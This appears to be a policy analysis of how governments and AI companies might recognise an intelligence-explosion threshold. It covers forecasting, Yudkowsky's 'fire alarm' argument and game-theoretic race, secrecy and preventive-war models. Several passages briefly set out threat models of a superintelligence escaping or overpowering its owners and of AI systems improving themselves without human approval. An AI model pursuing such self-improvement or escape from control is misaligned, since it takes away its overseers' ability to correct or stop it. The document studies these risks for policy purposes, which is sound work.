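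Twelve participants mentioned the advantage over competitors that a company would keep by not releasing its models. Ten mentioned scarce computing power, which a company can use either to serve customers or to do research. One guessed that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. But ten participants said that companies need revenue and investors, which pushes them to release what they have. Anthropic's unreleased models show that the expectation that companies would withhold models was at least partly right. If companies continue to do this, the public will see less of the evidence as it becomes more important.

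Participants named many different milestones as signs of rapid acceleration. The most common, coding ability, came up eight times. One professor's example was a model that writes 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. Others would look for an AI system that trains a medium-sized model on its own, a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity, or the moment when people can no longer understand how a model works.

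One company researcher was planning on the assumption that METR's time horizons would double every four months, and thought a 40-hour horizon might be five doublings away, which would put it in spring 2027. Progress seems to have been faster, but METR's tests cannot reliably show when a model passes 40 hours.

The participants disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One forecaster objected that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the danger. Anthropic faced this problem when it dropped a concrete test of entry-level research work and kept a test of pace, which is closer to the danger but harder to apply. Almost all participants favoured greater transparency. Transparency is easier to agree on because nobody has to decide beforehand what counts as crossing a line, but the disagreement will return when people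 have to interpret what companies disclose.

### Surveys and past forecasts

In larger surveys in 2016 and 2022, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers about the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 51 per cent thought the argument had at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct, and in 2022, 54 per cent did. Opinion changed little over those six years, even though AI itself changed a great deal.

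Survey answers can also depend heavily on wording. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky cites an example from AI Impacts' first survey. Some researchers were asked when machines would have an even chance of being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and they said in 121 years. Others were asked about every *task* instead, and they said 44 years. Yudkowsky thinks people were giving socially acceptable answers to a question they could not answer. One of his readers suggested a simpler explanation. The first group had already given dates for several particular occupations, each harder than the last, and may have felt obliged to put the final date later still. Under either explanation, the forecasts are a weak basis for policy because a change in wording can move them by 77 years.

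The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts and people with strong forecasting records. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do agree, the median expert expected it to happen in 2050. The panel could agree that AI had reached this level of ability without anyone having warned of it beforehand. In another report that year, the institute said that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

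Sceptics have made famous mistakes about other technologies. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Believers in AI have been wrong as well. In 1965 Good thought that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Some people expected that a computer would need something like general intelligence to beat the world chess champion, but IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997 with methods of little use for anything else.

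Yudkowsky chose Wright and Fermi as examples because they were wrong, and he concedes that other people said "fifty years" when that was true. A reader's comment on his essay explains how even a good forecaster could make Wright's mistake. If you roll a twenty-sided die until you get a 1, you should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even when the next roll will be the 1. The end comes as a surprise even though your forecast was correct given what you knew. If the remaining breakthroughs in AI arrive as unpredictably as that 1, better experts would not give better warnings. The steady growth of time horizons suggests that some progress is more predictable, but the hard tasks that remain may depend on unpredictable breakthroughs.

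### The argument that there is no fire alarm

Yudkowsky's essay begins with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, but only three of the eight groups of three did. If each student in a group had been as likely to report it as a lone student, independently of the others, 98 per cent of groups would have reported it. Yudkowsky thinks people in a group each try to look calm while checking how the others are reacting. In his view, a fire alarm works by making it common knowledge that people can leave without looking foolish.

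His argument about AI can be set out as follows.

1. People hesitate to act on an ambiguous danger if they might look foolish, unless it is common knowledge that action is acceptable.
2. Even leading experts often cannot tell whether a breakthrough is two years away or fifty, and everyone else knows less than they do.
3. After any advance, critics can plausibly reply that the task was easier than people had thought, as happened with chess.
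4. Sceptical researchers say they will believe AGI is near when they can see how to build it with their current tools, when their work stops feeling difficult, or when AI seems as intelligent as a person. All of these come too late.
5. Therefore, nothing short of a working AGI will make it common knowledge that AGI is near.
6. Therefore, people who wait for such a sign will act too late, and they should act while they are still uncertain.

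Premises 2 and 3 are well supported, and the disputes at the workshop were of this kind. Premise 4 is more doubtful because it generalises from a few articles, and many of Field and colleagues' participants named milestones that could come earlier. But Yudkowsky also predicted that each person who proposed an alarm would choose a different one, and the variety of those milestones suggests he was right.

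The step from 5 to 6 assumes that most people will not act without common knowledge. Katja Grace (2021), who led the AI Impacts surveys, disputes this and doubts that even real fire alarms work the way Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed where they were even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people ignored an alarm until someone in an official-looking vest told them to leave. Grace thinks that alarms mostly help by waking people up, giving them evidence that does not depend on their own judgement, and carrying some authority.

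Experts could come to agree on a warning without a single moment that convinces everyone. Grace argues that concern usually grows step by step, as a few people risk embarrassment and make it easier for others to speak. For example, a small number of worried scientists began investigating the ozone layer, and a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences helped bring about national bans on chemicals that damage it. She admits that this process is not obviously adequate for AI. It is also slow, and concern that takes years to build would be little use against an acceleration that takes months. Seventeen of Field and colleagues' participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

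In 2026, Hinton, Bengio and staff of two leading companies wrote openly about an intelligence explosion. OpenAI announced its fears about Astra within a day, and Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI research. Fear of looking foolish clearly did not stop these public warnings, which supports Grace's view about embarrassment. But the evidence remained open to argument, which supports Yudkowsky's view about evidence. METR and Naam, for example, disagreed about what caused Anthropic's acceleration.

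Grace also observes that people build fire alarms. Someone who is not in danger, and so has no reason to hide fear, decides in advance what will set off the alarm and what everyone must then do. The companies' capability thresholds work the same way, except that the companies that would have to respond can also change the thresholds, as Anthropic did when it dropped its threshold for entry-level research. Grace's reasoning suggests that someone outside the race should set the thresholds and decide what must happen when one is crossed.

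### Is there anything to recognise?

Some sceptics reject the assumption that there is a threshold. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that nobody has observed sustained self-improvement in the sixty years since Good described the idea. He says that experiments in self-improvement make modest gains for a cycle or two and then level off, and that humans came up with every major new design of recent years. He finds no "inflection point", or sudden change in the trend, and considers talk of superintelligence a distraction from the power that a few companies already have.

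His two main charts do not support such a strong conclusion. He calculated the line that he calls the observed trajectory, using a known formula to convert growth in training computing power into expected improvement, so the line would have been smooth however much AI systems were contributing to research. His other chart shows annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But MMLU scores cannot go above 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

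El Louadi's evidence also stops in November 2025, before METR found that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled. Growth models do not predict acceleration until AI supplies a large share of research labour, so we can learn little from its absence in earlier decades. His stronger argument is that companies have relied on ever more chips and staff to make progress. Nobody has yet shown that progress would keep speeding up without these increases.

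A company researcher among Field and colleagues' participants took a more moderate sceptical view, saying that people talk about self-improvement as if someone will one day try it and get it to work, but that it looks much more gradual. This fits the growth models, in which progress on either side of the critical value looks almost the same at first. On this view, progress could still accelerate, but there would be no clear moment at which to announce it.

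Some people who fear superintelligence also doubt that anyone would notice the threshold. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI with primate brains. A chimpanzee's brain is much like a human's but about a quarter of the size, and nobody could tell by looking at them that only one species would walk on the moon. The comparison shows that a small change in design can have enormous effects. It is less convincing as evidence that the threshold would go unnoticed, because developers can test what their systems do, and simple behavioural tests would quickly have distinguished humans from chimpanzees. A company would still have to run the right tests in time and tell others the results.

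### A warning that rivals would act on

Even if experts agreed on a warning, rivals might ignore it. A laboratory that stops work alone may lose the race, whereas someone who leaves a building because of a false alarm loses only a few minutes, whatever everyone else does. Each side therefore has to judge whether the other will also believe the warning and hold back.

Suppose A's government receives a warning and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B's government has received it too. A estimates that B has a 50 per cent chance of believing the warning if it has received it, and a 70 per cent chance of holding back if it believes it. Multiplying these gives a 28 per cent chance that B holds back. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, A should hold back too if that chance exceeds one in nine, so 28 per cent is enough. If mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side instead of 10, the chance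 has to exceed one half, so 28 per cent is too low. If B probably regards the warning as a trick, and so has only a 10 per cent chance of believing it, the chance that B holds back falls to about 6 per cent, and A should race whether mutual restraint is worth 10 or 3.

Which experts each government trusts therefore matters more than how many agree. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that people in China mostly think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years off, and that Chinese AI companies care about applications and profit. This is one person's impression from 2025, but if it is accurate, Chinese officials might see a warning from American laboratories as an attempt to slow their industry down. Chinese and Western scientists have issued warnings together. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, they declared that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human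 approval. But the declaration did not bind their governments, and "improve itself" could cover anything from a minor gain in efficiency to a fully automated laboratory. One participant in Field and colleagues' study expected checking compliance with such rules to be "a nightmare".

If experts warn only that the threshold is near, they may make racing more attractive, because each government will also hear that the prize is near. Restraint becomes more attractive if experts can show that crossing the threshold would be dangerous for whoever crossed first. If their evidence made racing alone worth less than mutual restraint, the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma, in which the rivals have a reason to coordinate.

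## What race models predict when one side expects to be first

A government that receives a warning has to judge what it would gain by crossing the threshold first and what its rival will do. Game theorists have built several models of this decision. Their conclusions depend mostly on how much worse losing the race is than winning it, and on how reliably going faster leads to winning.

### How much safety a lead can buy

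*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

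Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. The laggard's expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect *s* × (1 − *e*). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

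The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the laggard to overtake. It therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead, Δ, is at least *e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, with Δ as the gap between the top two.

With a lead of 0.2, doubling enmity from 0.5 to 1 cuts the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 per cent. If enmity were 0.2, the same lead would be enough for full safety. The proportions follow from the formula, but the figures are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to place a real laboratory's lead on this scale.

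Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that enmity can be high because the two sides are bitter rivals or because the technology is so powerful that losing the race would endanger the loser. A belief that the first to cross a threshold wins everything therefore raises enmity even if relations between the two governments stay the same. If enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the leader halves its safety.

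Only the laggard's enmity matters in the derivation, because only the laggard is deciding whether to overtake. A leader that doesn't believe the threshold exists still has to be careful about its lead if the laggard believes it does.

### When knowing the rival's position raises the danger

Armstrong and colleagues compare three states of information: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. They draw each team's capability at random from a range between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is small, the teams are close in capability and skimping on safety can easily decide who wins, whereas capability matters more when μ is large. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams.

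| Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that does not know its own capability cannot tell whether it is weak enough to need a gamble. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this state, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. Researchers leave this state as they learn what works, so better recognition of a threshold could make the race more dangerous even before anyone learns about a rival.

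Learning a rival's capability can make the race safer or more dangerous. Suppose that enmity is 1, capabilities range from 0 to 2, A has 1.8 and B has 1.7. If each knows only its own capability, both think they are probably well ahead, and A wins with a safety of 0.9. If each also knows the other's, A sees that it leads by only 0.1 and chooses a safety of 0.1, so the risk of disaster rises from 10 to 90 per cent. But if A has 0.9 and B has 0.1, the same knowledge lowers the risk from 55 to 20 per cent, because A chooses a safety of 0.45 when it knows only its own middling capability and 0.8 when it also knows B's.

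When capabilities are private, a dangerous outcome requires a weak winner, and therefore two weak sides, but when they are public it only requires the two sides to be close in capability. If capabilities vary widely, two sides are more likely to be close than to both be weak, which is why public knowledge is more dangerous in the rows where μ is 2. Adding competitors also makes a close second more likely. With enmity and μ both at 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk under public information from 67 to 83 per cent.

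Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always finishes first. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If each side's performance is its capability minus its safety, the probability that A wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × A's lead in performance)).

The *decisiveness* of the race, *m*, measures how reliably the better performer wins. With a performance lead of 0.1, A wins 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 per cent if *m* is 10, and 99 per cent if *m* is 50. Decisiveness is low when researchers are still searching among many ideas, and high when they know the steps and only have to carry them out.

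Risk usually rises with decisiveness, because a state has little reason to give up safety if the extra speed probably won't change who wins. Decisiveness also determines whether knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot (enmity 0.9, μ 1.44), public information is safer than private information when decisiveness, *m*, is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. A small gain in performance changes the odds most in a close race, so when luck starts to matter more, two states that know they are nearly level quickly become more careful, while states that know only their own capability adjust more slowly. Secrecy doesn't always make a decisive race much safer, though. As decisiveness goes to infinity, the original formulas apply, and for the plotted values they give a risk of about 49 per cent with or without knowledge of the rival.

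Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that openness is safer early in a race and secrecy is safer in its last stages. This advice is hard to follow if nobody can tell which stage the race has reached. If both governments publish their progress because they think the threshold is decades away when it is a year away, they will discover they are close just when that knowledge is most dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can make a race more dangerous, since states respond to how decisive they believe that progress to be.

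The historical evidence for the model is one case for each combination of public or private information and a small or large gap. In the case with private information and a large gap, the Soviet Union boasted about missiles it had not built, which led the United States to think it was far behind and to build quickly. The four cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they are a weak test of it.

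Danger also grows when the loser can cause a disaster. A race to superintelligence would probably involve many risky training runs and deployments by both sides rather than one final test by the winner. Each side then bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' equation for states that do not know their own capability, a state with an enmity of 1 chooses half as much safety when both sides' precautions count equally as when only the winner's count, unless it would choose full safety anyway.

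*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study published by GovAI, finds that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But in Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this line of work, a larger gap between the two makes the race safer when enmity is low and more dangerous when it is high. A desperate laggard may gamble because careful work has no chance of success.

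### Race or pause

Governments may not be able to choose an exact safety level. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can only race or pause to make their systems fully safe. If a racing state wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence. They base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, in which the median estimate for human extinction was often around 5 per cent and between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. These results make 15 per cent plausible, but they would also support other figures.

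The model has four variables:

- The *capability gap* is how far the leader is ahead.
- The *winner's advantage*, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The *cost of losing control*, C, is a multiple of the value of winning safely. It has no upper limit, so a disaster can be many times worse than losing to the rival.
- *Technological uncertainty*, σ, affects how likely the side with the better performance is to win.

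Different values lead to four strategic "worlds". Both states race in *Preemption* and pause in *Safe Harmony*. In *Trust*, they face a trust dilemma, so each does what it expects the other to do. In *Subversion*, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

Roussel and colleagues' equations give the following critical costs for two equally capable states.

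| Winner's advantage | σ | Both race, whatever they expect, if C is below | Both pause, whatever they expect, if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | No such cost | 2.0 |

Between the two costs, the states are in the Trust world. In the first row, a government will certainly race if it thinks losing control would be only as bad as winning would be good. If it thinks losing control would be five times as bad, its choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

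If one state has a lead of 0.2 and the other values are those in the first row, the laggard has a 12 per cent chance of winning when both states pause and a 38 per cent chance when it races alone. For any cost between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races even though the leader has paused. The two states agree about the danger, but they choose differently because one expects to be first and the other expects its rival to be.

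Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that certainty about this encourages racing. Their appendix does not support this reading, because σ there only measures how much luck affects who builds a superintelligence. The leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−gap/σ)) and the laggard wins otherwise, so somebody always builds one. σ is the inverse of decisiveness, *m*, in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, so a σ of 0.1 is the same as an *m* of 10. The two papers agree that certainty encourages racing because they use the same equation, so neither independently confirms the other.

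In this model, doubt about whether superintelligence is possible would not affect a state's choice between racing and pausing. If a state thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence is possible, its choice matters only if it is possible, so the expected benefits and dangers of racing both shrink to 30 per cent and the better choice stays the same. Doubt would favour pausing only if racing had a cost that the state would bear even if superintelligence turned out to be impossible, such as hundreds of billions spent on chips.

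In both models, confidence that a little more speed will decide the winner encourages racing. A government that is sure a threshold exists but has no idea which research will reach it gains little by cutting corners. The danger increases when each side thinks it knows the method and only has to carry it out faster than the other.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that a moratorium is becoming more realistic, because open letters, opinion polls and government summits since 2023 suggest that people increasingly fear losing control. But their model measures the harm from losing control relative to the prize. Advances that make superintelligence look more dangerous also make it look more valuable, and if both rise by the same proportion, a state's decision does not change.

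### Trust dilemma or "suicide region"

Katzke and Futerman's argument that the race is a trust dilemma starts from the assumption that makes racing attractive. Suppose that a superintelligence really would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that a racing state would have to get past three dangers before it could enjoy that advantage:

1. A rival that sees defeat coming has reason to risk a war to prevent it.
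2. A system that can overpower any army would also be able to overpower its owner. Its abilities would have to grow extremely fast to produce a decisive advantage, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it.
3. The few people who controlled the system could use it against their own country's political institutions.

The greater the military advantage, the greater these dangers. Believers in a decisive advantage therefore have more reason than sceptics to want mutual restraint.

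This is a good argument against treating victory as safe, but it does not establish which game the states are playing. If a government sees a 20 per cent chance of war, a 10 per cent chance of losing control and a 20 per cent chance of a takeover at home, it has about a 58 per cent chance of avoiding all three. If it considers each failure worthless and mutual restraint worth 70 per cent of a victory without any of them, it prefers restraint, and the game is a trust dilemma. If it considers restraint worth only half of such a victory, it prefers to race alone, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek security rather than expansion, which makes the first case more likely, so their conclusion is weaker for a government that wants to dominate.

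In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) reaches a much gloomier conclusion using methods economists developed to decide when a company should make an irreversible investment. The company usually gains by waiting when a mistake would be costly. Tan argues that waiting has no such benefit if a mistake by either side would ruin both.

In his model, V is the value of the AI system, π the probability that it is safe, D the cost of a disaster to each side, and I the cost of the investment. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

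- for the side that deploys first, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the side that follows, −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect which the state prefers. Each side prefers to lead whenever πV is greater than I, however terrible the disaster would be. In the suicide region, deployment has a negative expected value, but each side still prefers it to letting the other deploy.

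Suppose that V is 4, π is 0.8, D is 20 and I is 1. Deploying first is worth −1.8 and following is worth −4, so each side prefers to deploy. If D doubles to 40, the payoffs fall to −5.8 and −8, but deploying first is still better by 2.2, so each side still prefers it. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", meaning a limited AI disaster, would not stop the race by itself.

The calculation leaves out a third possibility, that neither side deploys, which is worth 0. With the original numbers, mutual restraint is best for both, deploying alone is worse, and holding back while the rival deploys is worst, which makes this a trust dilemma. Tan's states race because he assumes that each state's rival will deploy if that state does not.

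If a state that waits faces only a probability *p* that its rival will deploy, the cost of waiting is *p* × (1 − π)D, and the size of the disaster no longer cancels out. At a D of 20, the state should deploy only if *p* is above 45 per cent. That threshold rises to about 73 per cent at a D of 40 and 89 per cent at a D of 100. A warning shot can then encourage restraint by making each side fear disaster more and expect more caution from its rival.

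In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a revision from May 2026, Tan contrasts his model with one by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the first mover's advantage. In their model, states decide whether to start a race, while in Tan's they are already racing and take the rival's acceleration as given. The disagreement is therefore partly about facts, such as whether each government can still convince its rival that it would stop.

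Tan's pessimism is more convincing if the system's value keeps rising. Both sides then know that deployment will eventually have a positive expected value, and that restraint will probably end on the day it does. Each would rather deploy shortly before that day than let the rival go first. Knowing this, each wants to deploy a little earlier still, and the same reasoning can bring deployment forward into the suicide region. An agreement would have to bind both sides beyond the day when either would gain by breaking it.

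The problem gets worse when a state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If it thinks its own would be safe with probability 0.8 and the rival's with probability 0.7, then at a D of 20 it gains an extra 2 by deploying first. Tan calls this the *saviour premium*. It doubles if D doubles, so the people who fear disaster most can have the strongest reason to hurry, if they trust themselves more than their rivals. With these numbers, the state would rather deploy a system of no economic value than let its rival deploy one. Both sides can act on the belief that they are the safer one, even though at most one of them is right.

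Tan agrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues that knowledge of a rival becomes more dangerous as the race nears its end. If reliable monitoring shows the leader that the laggard is years from being able to deploy, the leader can take its time. But if it shows the laggard that the leader is about to deploy, the laggard may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### Does the first to cross win everything?

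The most alarming results in these models assume a winner's advantage close to 1. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenged that assumption in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), and Dung also co-authored the Roussel paper, which lets the advantage vary. The assumption holds only if a rival who arrives somewhat later can no longer protect itself. This is a much stronger claim than that a superintelligence would be useful to its owner, which is surely true.

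Growth models give a rough idea of what a lead in time would be worth. Suppose that software at first doubles in quality every six months, and that the laggard follows the same path six months behind the leader. The leader's software starts out twice as good. If returns to research are 1.2, progress sustains its own acceleration and the leader's relative advantage grows. Its software is 2.9 times as good as the laggard's once it has improved 32-fold, and almost six times as good once it has improved a thousandfold. If returns are 0.8, progress slows and the laggard catches up in relative terms, so the ratio has shrunk to 1.4 by the time the leader's software has improved 32-fold.

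Even so, a sixfold advantage in the efficiency of AI software is not obviously enough to defeat another great power. The laggard would have AI systems like those the leader had a few months earlier, and might be using some of them to defend its networks. It might also narrow the gap at once by stealing the leader's system. A decisive advantage is more plausible if the first doublings take weeks rather than months, or if one particular ability, such as breaking into computers, improves suddenly while defences do not. Katzke and Futerman think a leader is less likely to gain a decisive advantage by pulling away gradually, partly because ideas developed over several years tend to spread across borders.

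The leader must also overcome nuclear deterrence. Katzke and Futerman observe that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do so. A leader would therefore have to disable practically every weapon the rival could retaliate with. If the rival can launch from 200 places and the leader has an independent 99 per cent chance of disabling each one, it has only a 13 per cent chance of disabling them all, and on average two survive. To have a 90 per cent chance of disabling them all, it would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent at each.

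This calculation may overstate how hard the task is, because one attack on the rival's command system might disable many weapons at once. But the leader could not rehearse such an attack against the real system, and a single failure could mean losing a city. A cautious government would probably not rely on an untested plan even if a superintelligence recommended it. The laggard, meanwhile, cannot be sure that its deterrent would survive, so it may act as though the leader's advantage were decisive even if it isn't.

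The winner may therefore take everything, but that is much less certain than the models' extreme cases suggest. If governments stopped expecting it, their incentives would change even if superintelligence arrived on the same date. In the first model, a lead of 0.2 allows full safety once enmity falls to 0.2. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equal states with a winner's advantage of 0.3 never have to race, and fearing disaster twice as much as they value victory is enough to make both pause.

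### What each belief gives a state reason to do

A leader has reason to reveal its progress if it is far ahead and can prove it, because a laggard with no hope of winning may give up. If the gap is small, the laggard learns from that proof that it could win by cutting corners. A laggard may want to hide its weakness to keep its bargaining power, or exaggerate its strength to discourage the leader, but exaggerating can make the leader hurry.

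A leader may be able to share the prize without lowering its own expected payoff. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model has a safety of 0.2 and an expected payoff of 0.2. If it credibly promises the laggard half of the prize, the laggard's enmity falls to 0.5 and the leader can double its safety to 0.4. The leader keeps only half the prize but is twice as likely to enjoy it, so its expected payoff stays at 0.2, while the laggard's rises from 0 to 0.2. In Tan's model, with the numbers used above, the suicide region closes only if the follower receives at least 44 per cent of the prize. In either case, the laggard must believe that a state with a decisive advantage would keep its promise.

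If only one side believes in the threshold, the result depends on which side is ahead. Suppose again that the lead is 0.2, and that the believer has an enmity of 1 and the sceptic 0.2. A sceptical laggard would not overtake even a fully safe leader, so a believing leader can take every precaution if it knows that the laggard is a sceptic. If it assumes that the laggard shares its belief, it cuts its safety to 0.2 unnecessarily.

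A sceptical leader that assumes the laggard is also a sceptic chooses full safety. A laggard that believes in the threshold then lowers its own safety to just under 0.8 and wins, with a 20 per cent risk of disaster. If the leader knows about the laggard's belief, it cuts its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead, even though it does not believe in the threshold itself, and the risk is 80 per cent. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly note that a state might cut corners because it thinks its *rival* considers the race decisive. They leave a full model of such beliefs to later work, as do Roussel and colleagues.

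The table sets out the incentives that follow from these models when both sides calculate as the models assume.

| Belief | Race | Hide | Pause | Bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I expect to be first by a wide margin | Weak, unless a desperate rival may gamble | Weak if proof of my lead would make my rival give up, strong if it would provoke an attack | Strong if losing control would be costly | Fairly strong, since sharing the prize can buy safety |
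| I expect to be first by a narrow margin | Strong if extra speed is likely to decide the winner | Strong, because my rival may cut corners if it learns how close it is | Weak unless I can check that my rival has paused too | Strong if both sides fear disaster, but hard to do in time |
| I expect my rival to be first | Strong if the gap is small or losing would be ruinous | Strong if I want to conceal weakness or a hurried attempt to catch up | Weak unless disaster would be much worse than losing | Strong, though I have less to offer |
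| Neither of us knows who is ahead | Weak while luck matters most, stronger once speed seems decisive | Weak early in the race, strong near its end | Fairly strong, since neither can tell whether a gamble would help | Strongest before either side learns that it is ahead |
| Only I believe in the threshold | Strong if I am behind | Strong, because my rival's doubt works in my favour | Affordable if I am ahead and know that my rival is a sceptic | Weak, because an offer reveals my belief and may look like a trick |
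| Only my rival believes in the threshold | Weak until I learn what my rival believes | Weak, because I see nothing worth hiding | Weak, because I see only ordinary risks | Weak, although showing my rival my plans might calm it |

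## Preventive attack and sabotage when the threshold is hard to see

A side that expects its rival to cross the threshold first can also try to stop it by force. In a preventive attack, a state strikes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War* distinguishes this from pre-emptive war, in which a state attacks because whoever strikes first has an advantage. If a government bombs data centres because it fears what their AI will be able to do next year, the attack is preventive, even if the owner has no plans to attack anyone today.

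### Why a bargain can fail

War destroys things that both sides value, so both could usually do better by settling on the result they expect from fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a rising power cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, so a bargain that would avoid war fails.

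In an invented example, A and B divide something worth 100 a year for four years. Either can start a war in any year. The winner takes everything from then on, and the war reduces each side's total by 10. This year both have an even chance of winning, but A's AI programme will raise A's chance to 90 per cent, either all at once next year or in equal steps over three years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
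|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden shift: A's chance of winning | 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| What fighting from that year is worth to B | 190 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Gradual shift: A's chance of winning | 50% | 63% | 77% | 90% |
| What fighting from that year is worth to B | 190 | 100 | 37 | 0 |

Once A is stronger, it has no reason to offer B more than B could get by fighting. B therefore attacks in the first year if

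value of fighting now > 100 + value of fighting next year,

where 100 is the most that A can hand over this year. If the shift is sudden, fighting is worth 190 and waiting is worth at most 120, so B attacks. An even split for all four years would give each side 200 instead of 190. A would gladly promise one, but B knows that A could break the promise next year and that B could do little about it. If the shift is gradual, waiting is worth up to 200, and A can keep the peace by giving B 90 in the first year.

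A ends up equally strong in both cases, so the only difference is the speed of the change. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that several apparently different causes of war share this mechanism. Bargaining breaks down when the declining side's prospects in a war fall faster than its rival can compensate it. This is why a software intelligence explosion would be more dangerous than decades of ordinary progress to the same level of ability.

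A leading state could try to restrict how its own AI can be used. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that the United States could build its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a system without that rule. He doubts that it would accept such a strict limit. China would also have to verify that the rule was in every copy and that nobody could remove it. Delaney adds, more hopefully, that a state with a decisive advantage might still find war too costly, even if it were sure to win, because it would lose trade and divert resources from its own growth. If China believed this, it would have less to fear from falling behind.

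### Attacking on poor evidence

In the example, A's power grows by itself, but a government or company chooses to build a superintelligence, and its rival may be able to see it doing so. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro analysed this difference in *Known Unknowns* (2014). If the rival can see the decision clearly, it can threaten to attack, and the threat stops the project from starting without a war. If the decision is hidden, a state may be tempted to finish its project in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro also found that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against targets that are not arming.

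A simple calculation helps explain this last result. The numbers are purely illustrative. An attack pays if

chance of an imminent crossing × loss × share of the risk removed > cost of attacking.

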